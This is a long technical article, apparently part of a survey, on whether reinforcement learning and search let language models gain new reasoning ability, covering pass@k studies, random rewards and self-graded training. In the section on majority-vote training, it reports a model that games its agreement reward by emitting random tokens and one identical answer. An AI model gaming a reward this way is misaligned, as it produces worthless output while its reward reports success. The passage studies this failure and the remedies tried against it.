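In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the visit counts used in Monte Carlo tree search. In one example, the search had explored branch A eight times and branches B and C once each. Ordinary counting treated B and C as equally unexplored, even though B used the same substitution as A in different words and C used a different method. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every inferior strategy has m equivalent wordings, counting each wording separately eventually loses m times as much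 to exploration as counting them together.

They replaced the counts with an estimate of how familiar a passage is:

1. Each time the search produces a passage, the program pairs the model's internal representation of it with a fresh row of random numbers, each +1 or −1.
2. A small network learns to predict the row from the representation.
3. After one visit, the network can match the row exactly, and the average square of its predictions is 1. After n visits, its best prediction is the average of n random rows, and the expected square of that is 1/n.

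Small predictions therefore indicate a familiar passage. Similar passages have similar representations, so a visit to one also slightly raises the estimated counts of the others. Sixteen updates on one branch raised the estimated count by 5.5% for branches with the same reasoning and lowered it by 3.2% for branches with different reasoning.

### When a computer can check each step

Formal mathematics removes many of these difficulties. In a formal proof, a position is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a move is a proof step. The proof checker either rejects the step or returns the new list, and an empty list means the proof is complete. For example, one step in a proof that n² + n is always even might split the problem into two easier statements, one for even n and one for odd n.

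This makes DeepMind's AlphaProof the most similar to AlphaZero among systems built on language models. Its proof checker serves the same function as the rules of Go, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists it among the systems that use MCTS. On a hard problem, AlphaProof can also generate variants and train on them before returning to the original.

Formal proof still differs from Go. A proof step can introduce any formula, so there is no fixed list of moves, and the checker can't measure how close an unfinished proof is to success. But AlphaProof's medal-standard result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad is strong evidence that tree search can work with language models.

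Microsoft's rStar-Math used tree search to solve mathematics problems written in ordinary language, with a trained model scoring the steps. Its first round of solutions came from a larger model, so its improvement didn't come entirely from its own search.

### Search records from board games

Another approach is to run the search in games, where it works well, and teach a language model from the records. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, did this in four steps:

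1. They trained a separate network by self-play for each of four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello.
2. Each network searched selected positions with 50 simulations. The program recorded the chosen move, alternatives, likely replies and estimated values.
3. The program replayed the recorded moves under the rules, discarded any records that didn't match, and turned the rest into written reasoning.
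4. The language model saw only the position and wrote its own answer. A frozen teacher model also saw the search record, and training moved the language model's word probabilities towards the teacher's.

The language model therefore got guidance on every word, much as AlphaGo Zero did on every move. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues trained other copies in the same way on moves from a simple program that followed fixed rules without searching. The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, a subject that was not in the training material.

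| Model | Before | Trained without search records | Trained with search records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The smallest model gained 12.5 points, but 9.8 of them came without any search. It was a base model, so it may mostly have learned to work through a problem in order and give its answer in the required form. The other models gained almost nothing more from the search records than from the control.

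The search records made more difference in board games that the models had not trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base won 15% of these games before training, 35% after the control and 45% after training on search records. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, went from 53.7% to 55.8% after the control and to 62.7% after training on search records. So a language model can learn something from another system's search, but there is little sign so far that what it learns carries over to mathematics.

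### Whether a chain of thought is already a search

Dwarkesh Patel raised a common objection with Jang, that reasoning models may not need a search tree because they already try an approach, backtrack when it isn't working and try another. Jang agreed that they do something that looks like human reasoning without an explicit tree, but he thought some form of looking ahead might return.

DeepSeek's results support Patel's point. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 answers barely helped GPT-4o, although the 16 answers together were longer than one of R1's. Guo and colleagues explain that separate attempts can't build on each other, whereas a long chain of thought can make use of an earlier failure. The two models were trained very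 differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, but the explanation is plausible.

R1 also uses more tokens on harder problems: fewer than 7,000 on simple contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. In training, AlphaGo Zero did the same amount of search for every move, however obvious the move was.

But R1 can persist with a wrong approach. It solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on an average attempt, but solved 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A more thorough search within each attempt would presumably have closed some of that gap.

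A chain of thought also has a different role in training from AlphaGo Zero's search. R1-Zero was learning to write the chain as part of its output, and the whole chain, including dead ends, received a single reward. Backtracking improved the answers, but it did not give the model a target for each step the way AlphaGo Zero's search gave its network a target for each move.

It could provide one if developers trained the model to reach the same answers with less reasoning, as in Gwern's loop. The comment under *Planning in LLMs* describes the benefit as saved computation. The model learns nothing new about the outside world, but it gets a shortcut to the best answer it could already work out. AlphaGo Zero's network improved in the same way, though Go has nothing outside its rules to learn.

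### Whether the advantage survives training

A search can drive improvement as AlphaGo Zero's did only if it beats the model without search, and still beats it after the model has learned from the search's results. Otherwise the model stops improving after a round or two. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained two models on mathematics problems with different kinds of search, then tested each model with and without search. The scores are averages over five contests.

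| Search used in training | Qwen2.5-7B, no search in the test | Qwen2.5-7B, same search in the test | Qwen3-4B, no search in the test | Qwen3-4B, same search in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 27.5% (ordinary search) | 52.0% | 59.7% (ordinary search) |
| Ordinary search | 22.3% | 27.8% | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| Search with estimated counts | 24.3% | 32.8% | 54.0% | 66.5% |

Training with ordinary search improved the models' unaided answers by only about one point over reinforcement learning without a tree. The new counts raised the gain to between two and three points. Even after the models had trained with search, using it during the test added 8.5 points for one model and 12.5 for the other.

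However, the search took a lot of computation. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B generated about 1.05 million tokens per problem when it searched with the new counts. That is enough for 58 ordinary solutions, even if each one reached the 18,000-token limit that Zhang and colleagues set in training. During the test, the search also favoured branches whose answers agreed with the majority, so some of the gain may come from voting, which needs no tree and added several points to R1-Zero's AIME score.

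Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their search with a vote among ordinary answers that used the same number of tokens. A decisive experiment would make that comparison, train the model on what the search found, and repeat both steps for several rounds. In Go, search still helped a lot at the end of AlphaGo Zero's longest training run. If a search over language stayed even slightly better than voting from round to round, it would give reasoning models the part of AlphaGo Zero's method that they now mostly lack.

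## Whether training adds ability or brings out what was there

AlphaGo Zero's first moves were random, so all its skill at Go came from training. A reasoning model has already learned from human text before reinforcement learning begins. When reinforcement learning raises its scores, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may just solve more reliably the ones it sometimes got right. Gwern's and Todd's arguments depend on the first possibility.

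### Giving both models more attempts

To test whether training adds ability or brings out what was there, researchers compare the base model and the trained model on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, using a large k such as 256. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, it had some ability to solve that problem before training. If training adds ability, the trained model should still score higher when both models get 256 attempts.

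Training can raise pass@1, the average success rate, while lowering pass@256. Suppose a test has only two problems:

| | Success rate before training | Success rate after | Chance of success within 256 attempts before | Chance within 256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0.01% | 92% | 3% |
| Average | 5.5% | 45% | 96% | 51% |

When the untrained model attempts problem B in groups of eight, all eight attempts fail in about 92% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. Most of its learning therefore comes from problem A. Because the model uses the same parameters for both problems, learning the methods that help with A can make it less likely to use the rare approach that worked on B.

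Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, saw a milder version of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
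| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, the average success rate more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points. On new problems, the last 300 training steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

### Base models that overtook their trained versions

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1-8B. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models, by nearly 30 points in one case. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher with 128 attempts.

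In these tests, the trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved.

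The choice of training method made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, and each left pass@256 within about two points of the base model's. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tested, because it had learned from a stronger teacher.

One explanation for the contrast with AlphaGo Zero is that the space of possible texts is so large. A language model must first train on human text to get any rewards at all, but that training also keeps its attempts close to what it would have written anyway. Attempts that stray further are mostly nonsense, so reward training makes them less likely.

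Go has a similar trade-off. The 2016 AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained to imitate people, whose moves were more varied, than with the network trained further by self-play. AlphaGo Zero's search partly made up for the loss of variety by trying moves the network rated low.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by contrast, reported that similar training raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points, and called this strong evidence that training did more than reorder the model's answers. Yue and colleagues tested models from that project and found the opposite at large k, so the conclusion depends heavily on how many attempts the models get.

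### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k at large k is therefore a poor measure of reasoning when the answer is just a number. It proposes counting a problem only if the model gets it right in at least a fixed share of its attempts, such as one in five. This penalises guessing, but it also leaves out problems the model rarely solves, which pass@k at large k was meant to detect.

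Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, still counted rare successes, but only if the reasoning was sound as well as the answer correct. They had a small DeepSeek model judge each solution several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version as usual when only answers counted, but the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems when reasoning counted too. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training text was collected. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

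They also prove that rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Write q for the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α for the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β for the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is qα + (1 − q)β, so an attempt with sound reasoning beats the average by

α − [qα + (1 − q)β] = (1 − q)(α − β).

This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training favours sound reasoning. If flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer too, α − β is small and the effect is weak.

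Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school mathematics problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had at least one sound solution for 23 out of 25. In programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing every test, the base models still overtook the trained ones.

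### ProRL and longer training

In 2025, researchers at Nvidia used ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, to argue that earlier training runs may have been too short. According to Wen and colleagues, the Nvidia researchers suspected that those runs had covered only one subject and had stopped before the model had really begun to explore. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics. It used GRPO, limited how far the model could move from a reference copy, and regularly updated that copy, as DeepSeek had done. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a base model in the usual sense.

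*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which several of ProRL's developers co-wrote, compared the second version of the ProRL model with its starting model on 3,404 questions. Each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, depending on the question.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model solved | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved | 175 |
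| Neither solved | 793 |

Some of these results are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

ProRL still made the model far more reliable. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%, although the starting model also solved them all within 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, the ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model even at the highest number of attempts tested. On a counting task, it led 28% to 4% at first but trailed 30% to 40% after 1,024 attempts. So ProRL added some ability, but the model lost more elsewhere.

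Larger models lost much less. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 questions and lost 23, out of more than 2,900.

Further training does not always cause these losses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained two copies of one base model on the same set of mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions. With one attempt at each Minerva problem, the reinforcement-learning copy solved 40.8% and the fine-tuned copy 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement-learning copy solved 55.1%, compared with 63.2% for the base model and 66.9% for the fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning had an advantage, however, because the worked solutions showed the model steps it might never have found on its own.

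### Problems that the base model never solved

A clearer test uses a task at which the base model always fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured symbols on a tape. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. One puzzle might require a machine that accepts any tape containing green, green, red, blue, blue in that order.

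Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that had already had some training beyond the base stage, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Its average success rate was therefore probably below 0.03%. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 similar puzzles:

1. They first rewarded only complete solutions. The model found none and learned nothing.
2. They started again and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This got the model to produce an occasional complete solution, but after about 100 steps it stopped improving.
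3. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, then it climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something new. The model needed partial credit, though, because a pass-or-fail reward gave it nothing to learn from at the start. Easier problems can serve the same purpose. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that had always failed a task learned it after the training set included versions it could sometimes solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary training gets stuck because the problems that most need new ways of reasoning are also the ones that give no reward. Every game AlphaGo Zero played included easier problems, in the positions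 near the end.

Skills learned this way may not generalize far beyond the training problems. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations, but poorly on cases that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found almost no success on mathematics problems that required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to link three to five calculations in a chain, but only if it had already seen chains of two. A model that could do each calculation only separately did not learn to link them. The paper notes that another study found the opposite, so the result may depend on the task.

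A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues note, so no solution is strictly impossible for the base model. Before training, AlphaGo Zero likewise gave every legal move some probability. But with about 250 legal moves each turn, a random player would make a particular series of 100 good moves about once in 10^240 games. Few people would say that training merely brought out an ability AlphaGo Zero already had. Whether training added an ability depends on how unlikely the solution was at the start, and on whether the model had to learn other things before it could find it.

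### Models that improve under random rewards

If a model learns from being told which answers are right, it shouldn't improve when its rewards are decided by coin toss. With such rewards, the advantage A in GRPO's update is independent of the solution y, so the average update is the average of A multiplied by the average of ∇ log p(y|x). Both averages are zero, so the average update is zero too.

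In one well-known experiment, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 math problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, notes that Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse under random rewards, and that the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

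*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributed the effect mainly to memory. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on problems published after the model was released. Its training text had evidently included many of the test problems, and random rewards may have led it to recall the answers more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) later identified a group of layers in a Qwen model that appeared to trigger this recall.

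Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems at random and trained the model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond what the base model could do. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse quickly.

Memorization may not be the whole explanation. GRPO limits the size of each update, and some researchers think this limit favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen models tend to work through mathematics in the style of a computer program, which works well for them. Others reply that this effect is too small to explain the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that the data used in its own training runs was not already in Qwen's training data, though the test problems could still have been.

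In October 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues reported in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards produced gains on newly generated problems, which the model could not have memorised. They took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more specialised text. They then trained both on the same attempts with the same random rewards, in 16 separate runs. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the earlier one. A model's response to random rewards therefore depends partly on what it learned beforehand.

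The best runs improved much more. In one, the later version went from 13.5% to 80%. But averages are the fairer measure, because choosing the best run requires looking at the correct answers, which random rewards don't use.

Mao and colleagues also found that models with the same low score can improve by very different amounts with training. Two OLMo 2 versions both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

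Scores can rise even with random rewards, so a rising score doesn't prove that a model has learned anything from its verifier. Correct rewards may still teach a model something, since only they worked reliably on the new arithmetic problems.

### Which words training changes

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each, so the ability was already there. A much longer training run did improve the model's reasoning, raising its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

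Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens that account for the improvement from reinforcement learning, which had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions and compared its most likely next token with the trained model's at every step. Where the two differed, about 4% of the time, they used the trained model's token.

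| Who chose the tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's favourite token wherever the two models differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

A few borrowed words recovered about 90% of the gain. The mixture also kept more variety. It solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

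This suggests the base model could already carry out most of the steps. But the trained model had learned something about which step to take at important points, because the base model's own choices there helped much less. A few changes can still be a real gain in skill, much as a few well-chosen moves can decide a game of Go.

### Self-play, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning compared

The models in these experiments trained on problems supplied to them. A model that sets its own problems might explore more widely. Chae, Alam and Rastogi tested this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, using Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves its own Python puzzles. They compared self-play models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to their starting models. Self-play helped when k was small, but the starting models were ahead when k was large.

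The drop at large k was too small to be statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that self-play preserves more of the starting model's range than ordinary reinforcement learning does, perhaps because the problems it trains on are more varied. This remains a guess, because they didn't run the same test on models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

They did compare how many of the model's parameters each kind of training changed. For the 7-billion-parameter models:

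| Training | Share of parameters changed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97% |
| Self-play | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning on outside problems | 2% and 6% (two models) |

Chae and colleagues think self-play falls in between because the model both writes its training problems and learns to solve them. But they compared existing models that various groups had trained on different data, so other differences may explain the result. The number of changed parameters also doesn't measure how much a model has learned.

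They also argue that self-play cannot produce a solution that the starting model gives a probability of exactly zero. Since a language model gives every text some probability, this limit matters little in practice. The experiments are more informative, and they give no sign that self-play in its current form expands the range of problems a language model can solve, though it did for AlphaGo Zero.

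### Answers that nobody had written down

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.

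No human text contained these results, so language models are not limited to answers that people already know. Lucky guessing can't explain the results, because every step of a proof has to be right. But the results don't show which stage of training made them possible, and the companies haven't published how they trained these models. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models new ways to reason, or their base models may have been able to find the same proofs, but so rarely that nobody would have seen one. The published pass@k experiments can't show which is true, because they used much smaller models and probably far less training.

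A company could come close to settling the matter by testing its base model, its final model and several versions in between:

1. Choose problems that appeared after the base model's text was collected and whose solutions a computer can check in full. This rules out both memory and lucky guesses.
2. Give every version the same number of attempts, then repeat the test with equal computing power, since trained models usually write longer solutions.
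3. Increase the number of attempts until the base model catches up or the cost becomes too high. To be 95% sure of seeing a solution that the base model finds once in a million attempts, the company would need about 3 million attempts. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 30 billion tokens for a single problem.
4. Train the final model again on harder problems and repeat the test.

If the base model can match the trained model each time when given enough attempts, training has mainly made existing abilities more reliable. If each new model solves problems that its predecessor couldn't solve in any practical number of attempts, training is adding ability from round to round, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

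## What happens when nothing outside the model checks the answers

The rules of Go determine who won each game, but most questions have no comparable way to check an answer. No answer key lists the best treatment for an unusual patient, and no program can reliably score a legal argument. A model has to grade its own answers if it is to keep learning from such questions without people grading them. Several groups have tried this since 2025, and their models usually improved for a while, but many then stopped improving or got worse.

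### The gap between judging and producing

A model can learn from grading its own answers only if the answers it picks are right more often than its answers overall. This is plausible because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call this advantage the generation–verification gap, a term they take from earlier work. One way to measure it is to write p(y) for the probability that the model produces answer y, r(y) for its correctness (1 or 0), and w(y) for the weight that the model's own judgement gives it. The gap is the accuracy of the weighted answers minus the accuracy of the unweighted ones:

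Σ p(y) w(y) r(y) / Σ p(y) w(y) − Σ p(y) r(y) = Cov(w, r) / E[w].

E[w] is the average mark. The covariance, Cov(w, r), is positive when correct answers tend to get higher marks than wrong ones, so a judge can make many mistakes and still be useful.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, then accepts 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 36 wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 47% correct, a gap of seven points over the model's overall accuracy. If the model accepted 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero. If it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, the gap would be negative, and training on the accepted answers would make the model worse.

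### What a majority vote can add

The simplest way to get a judgement out of a model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, the chance that a majority of N attempts is right is

Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over every k greater than N/2,

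where N is odd and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of N.

| Attempts in the vote | Vote is right if p = 60% | Vote is right if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to say. At 60% it corrects errors, and at 40% it reinforces them.

Real questions often have many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer can win a vote without a majority. It only has to be more common than any other single answer. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10%, and the correct one wins almost any large vote.

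Majority voting can also lower accuracy when a model's average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of two-answer questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, but a majority vote over five answers is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, which lowers the overall accuracy to 58%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error of a majority vote into two parts. One is chance variation in the answers the model samples, which more attempts reduce. The other is bias, which arises when the model's most likely answer is wrong. They point out that bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. If 70% of a model's attempts agree, the votes look the same whether the shared answer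 is right or wrong.

### Training on majority votes

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used these votes as a reward in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). "Test-time" refers to the model training on the test questions, without seeing the answers.

1. The model writes 64 solutions to each question.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.
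4. GRPO, the update rule that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, adjusts the model, and the process repeats with new votes.

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 40.2% | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 24.0% | 55.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% | 0% | 40.8% | 51.0% |
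| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7% | 69.2% | 89.6% | 90.9% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on MATH-500 questions without the true answers, improved almost as much on them as a copy trained with the answers. Training on one set of questions also raised its scores on other sets, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

More surprisingly, the models became more accurate than their original majority votes. On another contest, AMC, a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's single attempts scored on average more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority vote. This could not happen if training on one question had no effect on the others. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement on a single question pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. But the model uses the same parameters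 for every question, so what it learns where the vote is right can change its answers to other questions and improve later votes.

Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its solutions within the token limit. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and it solved 71.2%. A solution that reaches the limit before giving an answer can't match the vote, so the reward favoured solutions that finished. On the hardest problems, where finishing is not enough, the gain was 17 points, compared with 45 on the easiest. Some Qwen models had also memorised many MATH-500 problems. The result for the DeepSeek model is more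 convincing because it had already learned to reason at length, though its gain of 17.5 points on AIME is only about five questions.

Zuo and colleagues also asked how a model could learn from such poor labels. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, the labels it chose by vote were right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Even when the label is wrong, a wrong attempt correctly gets 0 as long as it differs from the label, which they call a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, so they often differed from the label.

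A majority vote can give most attempts the right reward and still push the model towards a mistake. Suppose 17 out of 100 attempts agree on one wrong answer, 3 are correct, and the other 80 give various wrong answers. The vote correctly gives no reward to those 80, but it rewards the 17 wrong attempts and gives nothing to the 3 correct ones. Apart from gains in general habits such as finishing in time, the improvement must therefore come mainly from questions where the vote is right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which tries to explain when such rewards can replace a verifier, notes that researchers have not settled when this kind of training works.

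### When agreement replaces correctness

Shafayat and colleagues tested nearly the same method on larger sets of problems, and for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 attempts per problem, then tested it on contests not in the training data. On two of the three training sets, it reached about the same peak score as a copy trained with the true answers. Its peak score was about twice the original model's score.

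The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. The model improved at the usual rate for 400 to 600 updates, then its accuracy collapsed, while the copy trained with true answers kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training went past two full passes through the problems.

As accuracy fell, the model's reward jumped. The model had begun to write an essentially random string of tokens, followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward, which depends only on agreement among the model's attempts. If all 32 attempts answer "1", all 32 match the majority vote and receive the full reward. Once every attempt receives the same reward, the updates stop, so further training doesn't correct the model.

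Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stop in time. They set aside 1% of the problems with their true answers and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. The peak came at nearly the same point on every test they tried.
- Use fixed labels. They took all the votes from the original model before training began. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels, so training stayed stable, and it did about as well as with updated votes.
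- Train on easier problems. They kept only the third of the problems on which the model agreed with itself most. This greatly delayed the collapse, and the model did about as well as one trained on the full set with true answers.

The first remedy needs some human answers. The other two don't, but they limit what the model can learn, because it trains either on the original model's answers or on problems that are already fairly easy for it.

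The size of the training set may explain why Zuo and colleagues didn't see a collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, it soon settled on one answer to each, and its accuracy held. They suggest that with so few problems, the model can reach full agreement by learning a separate answer to each one. With a steady supply of new problems, it is easier to learn one answer for all of them.

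Researchers have since proposed further safeguards. Some compare a model's answers to related questions, and others check for signs that the correct answer is disappearing from the votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that these safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Voting on questions the model also wrote

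*R-Zero* goes a step further and has a model write the questions as well. It uses two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver. For each new mathematics question, the solver gives ten answers, and the most common one becomes the label. If a share s of the answers match it, the proposer earns

1 − 2|s − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The system then draws 8,000 questions, keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree, and trains the solver to match the labels.

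Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to about 49 or 50 after three rounds of training on self-made problems. Training on problems with human answers gave 50.6, so the self-made problems were nearly as useful. But most of the gain came in the first round, and the labels became steadily less accurate. The researchers measured this by having stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, answer samples of the questions.

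| Round | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Labels correct, according to Gemini | Solver's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 42% | 46.5 |

Neither judge is perfect, and their results differ by up to 14 points, but both show the same decline. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar decline in VisPlay, which trains on questions about images. VisPlay's estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

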